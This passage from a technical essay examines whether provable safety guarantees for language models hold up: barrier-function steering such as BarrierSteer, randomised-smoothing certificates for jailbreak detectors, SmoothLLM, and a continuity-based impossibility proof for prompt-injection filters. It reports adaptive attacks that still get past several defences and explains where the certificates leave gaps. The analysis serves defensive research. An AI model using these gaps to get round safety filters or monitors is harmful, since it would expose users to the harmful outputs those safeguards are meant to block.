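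A result that holds for "almost every" choice of weights is weaker than it may seem. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. For example, take the expression $w - y$, where $w$ is the weight and $y$ is the state. For any fixed $y$ it is non-zero for almost every $w$, yet for any fixed $w$ it is zero at $y = w$. A guarantee over a region therefore requires checking the actual model throughout that region.

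The guarantee also covers only one forward pass. Once the program has chosen a token, the longer text enters the first layer as a new starting state, which may lie outside the safe set. Even within a pass, the theorem bounds only the score of a vector. If that score is the expected harm of the next token, a threshold of 0.05 allows the dosage chatbot's 0.047 chance of writing "50". If the score is the harm of the token that greedy decoding would pick, it jumps where the chosen token changes, as the output of any decoder must, but the theorem requires a smooth score. Silvestre and colleagues suggest using a smooth approximation, which must be inaccurate near the jump.

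### Keeping a distance from the edge

An ordinary barrier lets $b$ come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error is enough to cross the threshold. Singh and colleagues keep the same continuous model but add a *barrier Lyapunov function*, for instance

$$V(b) = \ln\frac{b}{b-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $b$ falls towards a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. Whenever $b$ is below a target clearance $b_c$, the filter forces $V$ down towards its value at $b_c$. Since $V$ stays finite, $b$ never reaches $\varepsilon$. The theorem gives a floor:

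$$b(t) \ge \min\{b(0),\, b_c\} > \varepsilon.$$

With the paper's values of $\gamma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $b_c = 0.3$, a pass that starts with a clearance of 0.2 keeps a clearance of at least 0.2, so its toxicity score never exceeds 0.3.

This holds only for some starting states. With those settings and a clearance of 0.2, $b$ must already be rising by at least 0.115 per unit of depth. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that fail this test, and prompts written to elicit harm seem the most likely to fail it. The theorem also assumes that the control can be as large as necessary, and it stops applying if the state reaches a region where the control has no effect on the score.

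The filter can tolerate some error in the control it applies. If the error is at most $\delta$ and a unit of control changes the rate of $b_1$ by at most $G$, tightening the filter's condition by $G\delta$ preserves the same floor. Without tightening, the clearance shrinks gradually. For the settings above, I get an error limit of $\delta^* = 0.117/G$, within which a pass that starts with enough clearance stays above $\varepsilon$.

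This budget covers only errors that enter through the first token's vector. Sampling a token changes the end of the text, and the model does not include sampling.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials, the score never crossed the toxicity threshold with either their filter or an ordinary barrier. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary barrier, but the new filter used 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of trials the clearance still fell below $\varepsilon$, which the theorem rules out. The researchers suspect the simulation's finite time steps caused this, but they haven't checked by using smaller ones. A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so its steps can't be made smaller to bring it closer to the continuous model. Under deliberate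 disturbances of up to 0.10, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the untightened filter and 55% with the ordinary barrier. At 0.20 the figures were 65% and 78%.

### One decoding step in BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer counts time in tokens. Its state is the hidden state $h_t$ at layer 20, and Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn the barrier from examples. They run a model on harmful requests, label each response safe or unsafe with an automated judge, and train small neural networks to give positive values to hidden states from safe responses and negative values to the rest. During generation, if the barrier is negative at $h_t$, the program finds the movement $u$ that is closest to the actual movement $h_t - h_{t-1}$ and satisfies

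$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0.$$

It then replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u$, and the remaining layers compute the next token's probabilities from there.

Suppose the dosage chatbot has just written "take", and that the barrier is linear with slope 1 around the states involved. The barrier value has fallen from 0.30 to −0.10 since the previous token, because the model now gives "50" a probability of 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the movement must raise the barrier by at least $0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.01$. Adding this movement to the previous state gives a corrected value of 0.31, well inside the safe set. If the correction cuts the probability of "50" to 0.02, the program will still draw it one time in fifty. The next hidden state then comes from the text "take 50", and its barrier value might be −0.60, whereas "take 5" would have given 0.35. The filter can correct this state too,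 but "50" remains in the text.

The theorem behind BarrierSteer doesn't cover this jump. It assumes that the hidden state moves smoothly and that the control moves it directly. Under those assumptions, a safe state stays safe, and the violation at an unsafe state is multiplied by $e^{-\alpha}$, so a barrier value of −0.10 would rise only to −0.09. The program reaches 0.31 because it adds the movement to the previous state instead of the current one. If the previous state had a barrier value of −0.30, the actual movement to −0.10 would already have raised the barrier by more than the required 0.01, so the program would leave the state at −0.10, which is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction might not bring the state into the safe set.

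In a standard transformer, the control influences the next state even less than the theorem assumes. Changing a vector at layer 20 affects only the layers above it. The next token's vector at layer 20 depends on the text and the layers below, so the correction can influence it only by changing which token the program samples.

### How small would the jumps have to be?

A discrete-time proof can allow for jumps if they are small. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, study controllers that work in a compressed space, with simulated vehicles and not language as their examples. Suppose the next state can land up to $e$ away from where the filter's model predicts, and the barrier has Lipschitz constant $L$. The step condition then weakens to

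$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_t) - Le.$$

If $b(x_t)$ is at least $-Le/\alpha$, the right-hand side is too, so the barrier value never falls below that level. The system is safe if every state with a barrier value of at least $-Le/\alpha$ is harmless.

The overdose in the example has a barrier value of −0.60. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, excluding it requires $e$ to be below 0.06 for every token the program might draw. But "5" and "50" lead to states whose barrier values are 0.95 apart, so any prediction made before the draw is at least 0.475 away from one of them, however good the prediction model is. The filter would have to rule out "50" before sampling, as decoding filters do when they predict whether the finished text will be safe.

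One can also accept the jumps and bound the probability of leaving the safe set. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes such bounds for systems with random steps. If the barrier never exceeds $B$, and its average next value is always at least $a$ times its current value, with $a$ at most 1, then the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

$$1 - a^K\,\frac{b(x_0)}{B}.$$

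In the dosage example, the average next value is $0.98 \times 0.35 - 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.331$, which is above 0.31, so the step satisfies the condition with $a = 1$ even though one of the two tokens is an overdose. If the same held at every step and $B$ were 1, the bound would be 0.69. A bound of 0.01 would require a starting value at 99% of the maximum. If the average could fall by 1% per token, the bound over 100 tokens would be at least 0.63 from any starting point.

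### Results on real models

BarrierSteer has no such proof, but it blocks many attacks. The table gives percentages before and after steering. The known attacks are nine methods from HarmBench, applied to 80 harmful behaviours that Tran and colleagues kept out of training. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model. The last two columns show the percentages of harmless prompts the model refused and school mathematics problems it solved.

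| Model | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

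Known attacks still succeeded 5% to 24% of the time against SaP, the closest competing method, which uses flat boundaries and a slower search. BarrierSteer also adds little running time. On Qwen2, generation took 35 seconds without either method, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

The method looks best against known attacks, but the same nine attack methods appeared in training, and the judge that labelled the training responses also scored the final ones. The adaptive attack is a harder test, and its results depend heavily on the steering strength $\alpha$. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.01 for this table, but the figures for every model except Qwen2 match its separate results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack still succeeded against Ministral 61% of the time. For Gemma, the lowest attack success rate across seven strengths was 53%, and it varied widely between runs. The other six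 strengths gave 64% to 73%, hardly different from no defence.

Stronger steering also makes a model less useful. With $\alpha = 1$, the adaptive attack on Qwen2 succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Its mathematics performance also fell, even at the weakest setting and under three other steering methods, so something in the shared set-up may be responsible.

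### The classifier's region and the harmless texts

Even perfect control would only keep the state in the region that a classifier labels safe, which could still contain unsafe states. Lutkus and colleagues avoid this problem by including a point in their compressed safe set only if no unsafe state of the original system maps to it. For two vehicles, the unsafe states are collisions, which can be fully described geometrically. Applying the same definition to text would require knowing the vector of every harmful text.

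BarrierSteer learns its safe region only from labelled examples, and it labels every token in an unsafe response as unsafe. The "take" in "take 50 mg" therefore counts as unsafe before the dose appears. The learned region may partly reflect a general sign of harmful content. In one experiment, a barrier trained only on copyright violations cut Qwen2's harmful responses across 14 categories of harm from 22.8% to 5.7%. This breadth is useful, but a wrong dose in an otherwise helpful answer may not show that general sign.

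Tran and colleagues reply that developers can train a new barrier for each newly discovered harm and combine it with the old ones. They merge barriers $b_1, \dots, b_K$ into

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k},$$

which is never higher than the lowest of them. Combining all 14 reduced harmful responses to 0.86%. However, this result used $\kappa = 0.01$, at which $B$ is positive only if the barriers average at least $\ln(14)/0.01$, or about 264, although each one's own boundary is at zero. Once any barrier triggers a correction, the program therefore steers far beyond the learned boundaries. It also used $\alpha = 1$, the strength at which Qwen2 refused most harmless prompts in the other experiment, and the paper reports only the harmful rate here. With Gemma, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71.0% to 44.3%.

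Singh and colleagues use a margin to account for the difference between the smooth score inside the filter and the real classifier's score. If the two scores always differ by at most $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ for the smooth score leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ for the real one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that is at least 0.05. The same argument would extend to actual harm if the classifier's worst error were small. But a classifier that gives the harmful instruction "take 50 mg" a score of 0.1 is wrong by 0.9, and with a threshold of 0.5 the margin is at most 0.5, too small to cover that error.

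## Can added noise supply the missing smoothness?

Covering arguments and barriers need a score with a small, proven Lipschitz constant, and large networks rarely have one. *Randomised smoothing* creates one by adding random noise to the input many times, scoring every noisy copy, and replacing the original score with the average. Two nearby inputs produce mostly the same noisy copies, so their averages must be close, however abruptly the original score jumps. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it works for models of any size.

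### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Let $x$ be the list of a prompt's embeddings and $f$ any score between 0 and 1. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every coordinate, the smoothed score is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma Z)],$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Suppose $g(x) = p$, and someone moves the embeddings a distance $d$ to $x'$. To see how far $g$ can fall, we can construct the worst possible $f$. It must equal 1 on a set of noisy copies with total probability $p$ around $x$, and the worst choice is the set that is least probable around $x'$.

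Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat this as a knapsack problem. Each noisy copy uses up part of the allowance $p$, and the copies that add least to the score at $x'$ go in first. For Gaussian noise, the chosen copies fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. This recovers a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

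$$g(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $u$. The right-hand side stays above 0.5 as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the worst-case $f$ reaches the bound exactly.

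The smoothed score also has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 0.80 when $\sigma = 0.5$. This is far below the 50 that the dosage pair required, so the smoothed judge can barely distinguish the two doses. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are 0.02 apart, so their smoothed scores can differ by at most 0.016. If the judge gives the right dose a harm score of 0.05, it can give the overdose at most 0.066.

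With less noise, the judge can distinguish the two doses. For the right dose to score 0.1 and the overdose 0.9, $\sigma$ can be at most 0.0078. At that noise level, the certified radius around either dose is 0.01, the same limit that the dosage pair imposed without noise. Smoothing makes the certificate valid for any judge, but increasing the radius makes the judge unable to separate texts that are close together.

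The certificate also covers only $g$. An operator who deploys the original $f$ instead has no guarantee, because the value of $f$ can still jump right next to the tested prompt.

### Hiding and deleting tokens

Noise can also act on the tokens themselves. Suppose the program hides each token independently with probability $\beta$, and someone changes $d$ tokens. We can compare the original and changed prompts with the same positions hidden in both. If all $d$ changed positions are hidden, which happens with probability $\beta^d$, the two noisy prompts are identical. The average therefore changes by at most $1 - \beta^d$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and three changed tokens, it changes by at most $1 - 0.729 = 0.271$, so an average above 0.771 stays above 0.5.

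This needs no embedding or distance between tokens, but the judge receives on average only two tokens of a 20-token prompt. The "50" that makes a dose an overdose is visible only a tenth of the time, so the average scores of the two doses differ by at most 0.1.

Randomly hiding tokens gives a certificate that covers only replacements. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens instead, and its certificate also covers insertions and deletions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why deletion alone is enough. Two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their words in the same order, so random deletion can reduce both to the same shorter text.

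*CERT-ED* tested this on text classifiers. The table gives accuracy and the median number of edits certified at two deletion rates.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no deletion | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |

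At a deletion rate of 90%, a majority vote cannot certify more than six edits, because $0.9^7$ is below 0.5. The spam filter reaches this limit with almost no loss of accuracy. Signs of spam probably appear in many places in a message, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise it. Film reviews are about as long as the spam messages but tolerate fewer edits, which is consistent with this explanation. A prescription differs from spam because one token decides whether it is safe.

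Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so Huang and colleagues make the deletion rate depend on length. They report that the median certified set contains up to $10^{30}$ times as many texts as under earlier methods. In the *CERT-ED* results for film reviews, each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about $10^7$, since the edit can fall at any of hundreds of positions and introduce any of some 50,000 tokens. A factor of $10^{30}$ therefore corresponds to only four or five more edits.

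### How many edits fit inside an embedding radius?

A radius in embedding space is hard to translate into changes to a real text. If any two token vectors are 1 apart, replacing $k$ tokens moves the prompt by $\sqrt{k}$, so the radius of 0.64 from the first example doesn't cover one replacement. With the same noise, covering one requires $p$ above 0.977, and covering three requires $p$ above 0.9997. As in the covering argument, most points in the ball don't correspond to any text.

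Insertions and deletions are harder still to cover. *CERT-ED* examines Text-CRS, an earlier method that combines noise on the token vectors with random reordering. The Text-CRS certificate covers reordering only up to a limit on the total number of places that words move. Deleting the first of ten words moves nine words forward by one place and sends the gap nine places to the end, a total of 18. For a text of this length, the method can certify a total of at most 10. It therefore cannot guarantee safety against deleting or inserting a single arbitrary word in any text longer than two words.

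Balls around whole-sentence embeddings have a related problem. *NLP Verification* (2024) found that regions that are easier to verify tend to contain fewer real rewordings. The paper instead embeds real rewordings and encloses them in a shape, so that the region at least contains text people might write.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML 2026, uses both kinds of noise. It selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, so its certificate accounts for how many tokens changed and how far each one moved. To handle text appended to a prompt, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats the added text as a fixed-length replacement.

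In a simple version of such a bound, the program keeps each token with probability 0.1 and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the ones it keeps, and three tokens move by 0.1 each. There is a 0.271 chance that the program keeps at least one changed token. Even if it keeps all three, the noise hides most of the change, so the average score moves by at most 0.14. The combined bound is $0.271 \times 0.14$, or about 0.04, compared with 0.27 from counting tokens alone. However, the gain is largest for replacements whose embeddings are close, and "5" and "50" may well be such a pair.

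Another approach is to permit only changes that preserve meaning. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues design their certificate for changes such as synonym swaps, and describe earlier bounds based on word deletion as loose. Changing a dose is not a synonym swap, so a judge can in principle be stable under every permitted change and still distinguish the two prescriptions. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the synonym list, and an attacker can make changes outside it.

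### Turning an answer into a verdict

A chatbot's answers are text, so they must be assigned scores or classes before they can be averaged. The classes must be broader than exact wording, because two noisy copies of an input rarely produce exactly the same words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to sort each answer into a class such as "harmful" or "harmless". For a robot, the classes can be its possible actions. For general questions, another model can group answers that mean the same thing.

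The models take an image and a text prompt. The method keeps the prompt fixed, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, generates an answer for each noisy copy, and counts how many answers a judge labels harmless. If a share $p$ of the answers, above one half, is harmless, the majority stays harmless for every image within a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of the original. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the prompt.

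A guarantee that most answers are harmless is weak if the user receives only one sampled answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the Gaussian bound allows 19% of answers to be harmful at a distance of 0.2, and half of them at the edge of the certified ball. To keep the harmful share below 5% at a distance of 0.2, at least 98% of answers must be harmless at the tested image. Bounding expected risk requires this stricter calculation, which uses the same formula.

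The judge also makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that it gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever class the answer belongs to. If the true share of harmless answers is $p$, the judge reports

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the true share is 0.944. Symmetrical errors like these move every share towards one half, so a reported majority understates the true one. The researchers conclude that $q$ is safe to use even if $\varepsilon$ is unknown, provided $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

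That conclusion fails when the judge is lenient. Suppose only 40% of answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of them correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless. The measured harmless share is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. The judge's overall error rate is 0.24, and with that rate the formula raises the estimate from 0.64 to 0.77. Subtracting the overall error rate from the measured share instead gives 0.40, which is the correct value here and a valid lower bound in general.

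The error rate must hold for the answers that altered images produce as well as for ordinary ones. In the comparison with human labels described at the beginning, automated judges were barely better than chance on the attacked answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of 0.02 in $q$ becomes an error of 0.2 in $p$.

### How large are the recent certificates?

Chen and colleagues certify a detector that reads the prompt, so they don't have to judge answers. The certified radius is the number of tokens someone can replace in a harmful request with the smoothed detector still guaranteed to flag it. When the noise replaced 10% of tokens at random, the average radius across 50 harmful requests was 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one built on Llama-3-8B.

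Two tokens is close to the useful maximum for such short requests. The researchers estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove from each request to eliminate its harmful meaning, then subtracted one, which gave an average of 2.12. Once the harmful meaning is gone, a detector that still flagged the request would be raising a false alarm.

The result depends on a very low threshold. The detector treats a prompt as harmful if it flags more than 46 in a million of the prompt's noisy copies. At a threshold of 0.1, the masking bound gives a certified radius of zero, because a changed token stays visible 90% of the time and could lower the fraction flagged by 0.9. Even at the low threshold, masking 10% of tokens can never certify more than four replacements, since $0.1^5$ is below 46 in a million.

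Such a threshold makes false alarms likely unless the detector is extremely reliable on noisy text. A harmless prompt would count as harmful if the detector wrongly flagged one copy in 10,000. About 100,000 copies must go unflagged to show with 99% confidence that a prompt is below the threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, which they say does not independently estimate the false alarm rate.

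In tests against known attacks, a diffusion language model repaired each noisy prompt before further processing. The certificate still holds with this *purification* step, because the repair and the detector together form one function of the noisy text, and the certificate applies to any such function. Better repair raises the share of noisy copies that the detector recognises, which enlarges the certified radius.

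Those tests also show why noisy defences need a proof. Under the strongest attack, models with noise-free defences refused at most 2% of harmful requests, while models with noise-based defences still refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't take the higher refusal rates as evidence of real robustness. The attack could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means, so the noise probably made successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

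When changes are permitted only after a fixed opening in the prompt, the certified radius for Llama-3-8B rises to 6.41 replacements with 25% noise. With 100% noise, the radius becomes infinite because the program replaces everything after the first ten tokens, so the detector receives neither the changes nor most of the request.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies prompts that combine text and an image. It studies cases where the text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together, as in some hateful memes. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both change. For example, if the smoothed score is 0.65 and the cut-off is 0.5, the worst text change and the worst image change might each lower the score to 0.55, which is still above the cut-off,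 but together they can lower it to 0.46, which is below.

The joint calculation gave an average image radius of 3.76 when one token of added text was allowed, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. The average text budget was 3.07 added tokens. These averages don't hold at the same time, because the permitted image change shrinks as the text budget grows. They come from 100 examples where at least one method had certified something. For token changes anywhere in the prompt, the average budget was only 0.33, so many examples had no text guarantee. The method uses the same low threshold as Chen and colleagues.

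### A radius that its own proof rules out

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certified radii. They train a model to recognise harmful requests from a random subset of the tokens, then take a majority vote over many subsets. When each subset keeps 70% of the tokens, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

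The theorem behind this figure states the wrong margin. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a random subset contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the leading verdict's probability to exceed the other's by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but the proof derives $2 - 2\rho$. The proof's margin is correct because a change can shift up to $1-\rho$ of the probability from the leading verdict to the other, which narrows the gap by twice that amount.

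One changed token is enough to show the difference. Suppose the program keeps 70% of the tokens, so $\rho$ is 0.3, and the model always refuses unless it sees one particular token. Without that token, the vote to refuse is unanimous. Its lead is 1, and the theorem requires only 0.4. When the token is inserted, 70% of the subsets contain it, so the vote flips.

The correct condition can never hold when $\rho$ is 0.5 or less, which caps the radius. The table shows this cap, the reported medians, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

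| Tokens kept | Reported radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

With 70% of tokens kept and the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used, even the mistaken inequality could certify at most seven tokens, so there must be another error too. Their test results don't depend on the theorem. The defence reduced one strong attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence that the training helps against that attack.

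### Guarantees that depend on the attack

Some attack strings stop working after small random changes to their characters. *SmoothLLM* (2023) uses this by making several altered copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed.

Suppose a random alteration changes that many characters 80% of the time, and the program uses 11 copies. If such a change always defeats the attack, as assumed, the attack loses the vote with probability of at least 0.988. If the attack survives one such change in five, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.83. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that assumption with one that allows a small rate of survival, which it estimates from tests. Its tests covered only models with 7 billion parameters, and it acknowledges that the estimates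 may not carry over to other attacks or models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this family of defences in general, which also work for models whose internals are secret.

These guarantees give the rate at which the vote defeats an attack with stated properties. The Gaussian and masking certificates cover every change within the budget, including those made by attacks not yet invented.

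### What the noise costs

Smoothing multiplies the computation needed to answer a prompt by the number of noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request to compute their certificates. In six of their configurations, using 10,000 instead lowered the average radius for random replacement from 1.63 to 1.37 tokens. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which took about 500 seconds per example on a high-end graphics processor. Seferis and colleagues argue that one can cut the usual 10,000 to 100,000 samples by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss on average.

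The largest possible radius still shrinks when fewer noisy copies are tested. If all 100 copies give a harmless answer, the probability $p$ of a harmless answer is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If all 100,000 copies do, the radius is 1.9.

Answers also get worse when the model writes them from noisy prompts. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the prompt's embeddings and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote among ten noisy copies. The method comes with no certificate. On Vicuna-13B, noise at level 1.0 reduced the success rate of one attack from 94% to 2%, and of another from 84% to 30%. But the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed fell from 47% to 27.5%, and its win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness,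 fell from 61.5% to 50.3%.

A smoothed detector avoids this loss because the chatbot can answer the original prompt once the detector has cleared it. But the certificate covers only the detector's verdict, and the chatbot can still give a harmful answer to a prompt that looks harmless.

### Stability measured on average

Noise is not the only way to avoid a worst-case Lipschitz constant. In 2024, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, proposed a measure that applies to text and images alike, because it uses distances between a network's hidden states instead of distances between inputs. For an input $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$ and loss $\ell(x)$, the measure of the model's error, they define the *volatility*

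$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[\frac{|\ell(x) - \ell(x')|}{d(h(x), h(x'))}\right],$$

where $x'$ is another input from the data. A model is *knowledge continuous* at level $\varepsilon$ if the average of $v(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$. A Lipschitz constant would be the largest of these ratios, whereas knowledge continuity uses their average.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. In its simplest form, among inputs whose hidden states lie within $\delta$ of that of a reference input, at most a share $\varepsilon\delta/\eta$ differ from it in loss by more than $\eta$. This holds because a loss change above $\eta$ within a distance $\delta$ requires a ratio of loss change to distance above $\eta/\delta$, and only a limited share of ratios can be that far above their average. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the share is at most 10%.

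Sun and colleagues chose an average partly because hidden-state space contains "dead space", regions that no text reaches, where a worst-case bound would not describe any real text. They also use the measure to train more robust classifiers and to find fragile layers. As a bound on harm, though, the measure can miss the cases that matter. If we replace the loss with harm scores, the dosage pair has a ratio of 50. If one pair in a million is like this, such pairs add only 0.00005 to the average, so a model could score very well with an overdose right next to a correct prescription. The guarantee also weights inputs by how often they occur in the data, so it need not hold for inputs an attacker chooses.

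## Do impossibility proofs that assume continuity apply to real text?

*The Defense Trilemma*, by Bhatt and colleagues, uses continuity to prove that a whole class of prompt filters must fail. These filters are meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model and can't reject one outright. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer in the proof language Lean, so the main question is whether the assumptions fit text.

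### Why a continuous filter misses a point

Let $X$ be a connected metric space of prompts, $f$ a continuous harm score and $\tau$ the cut-off. A prompt is safe if $f(x) < \tau$. A filter is a map $D$ from $X$ to itself. It preserves utility if $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt, and it is complete if $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt. If $X$ contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no continuous filter is complete and preserves utility.

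Because $D$ is continuous, the set of points it leaves unchanged is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. This set also contains the safe set, which is open because $f$ is continuous. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe set is neither, so it isn't closed, and some point $z$ outside it is a limit of safe points. The scores of those safe points are below $\tau$ and approach $f(z)$, so $f(z) \le \tau$. But $z$ isn't safe, so $f(z) = \tau$. Since $D$ leaves the safe points unchanged, it also leaves their limit $z$ unchanged and therefore isn't complete.

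If the filter rewords safe prompts but changes their scores by at most $\varepsilon$, there is still a point $z$ on the edge with $f(D(z)) \ge \tau - \varepsilon$.

The failure at $z$ is the smallest possible, a score exactly at the cut-off $\tau$. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A filter that replaces every point above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, and never outputs a score above 0.5. It fails only because a score of exactly 0.5 doesn't count as safe. A companion paper, *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), does count it as safe, so its map of GPT-5-Mini, where the highest score is exactly 0.50, has no unsafe cells. Under that convention, the impossibility depends on the shape of the safe set. If unsafe prompts fill the middle of a disc and safe ones form a ring around them, no continuous filter can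 move the whole middle into the ring while leaving the ring unchanged, so some outputs stay strictly above the cut-off.

A Lipschitz version describes what happens near $z$. If $f$ has constant $L$ and $D$ has constant $K$, then

$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK\,d(x,z).$$

Because $D(z) = z$, the output $D(x)$ lies within $K\,d(x,z)$ of $z$, and the score can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This limits how far below the cut-off a filter can lower the scores of prompts near $z$, but it doesn't guarantee that any of those scores stay above the cut-off. With $\tau = 0.5$, $L = 50$ and $K = 1$, the lower bound on the score reaches 0 at a distance of 0.01 from $z$, so it no longer limits the filter.

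A third theorem does show that a region stays unsafe. Let $\ell$ be the largest change in score per unit of distance over the filter's moves. The filter moves $x$ by at most $(K+1)\,d(x,z)$, so it lowers the score by at most $\ell(K+1)\,d(x,z)$, and any prompt that exceeds $\tau$ by more than this stays unsafe. Such prompts exist if the score rises from $z$ with slope $G > \ell(K+1)$. $K$ is at least 1 because the filter preserves distances between safe prompts. Every move must therefore change the score at less than half the rate $G$, so the theorem applies only to filters that move prompts in directions where risk changes slowly.

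### Is there any text at that point?

Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample to show that the impossibility proof requires a connected space. The counterexample has only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and a filter that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one. This filter is continuous, because every map on a discrete set is, and it is also complete and preserves utility. The set of all real prompts is discrete too, so the counterexample applies to ordinary text.

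They apply the theorem to text by using the Tietze extension theorem, described earlier, to construct a continuous surface through the scores of finitely many prompts. The trilemma then holds on every such surface. *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*, a page on the project's website, concludes that the impossibility is a property of the data and doesn't depend on how one interpolates between the prompts.

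That conclusion is true of the surface, but there may be no text at the point $z$. *From Discrete to Continuous*, on the same site, gives an example in which four prompts score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and the cut-off is 0.50. Since $f(z) = 0.50$, $z$ can't be any of the four. If an untested prompt is at $z$, its score comes from the interpolation, and its true risk could be anything. If risk is always 0 or 1, no prompt has a true risk of 0.50.

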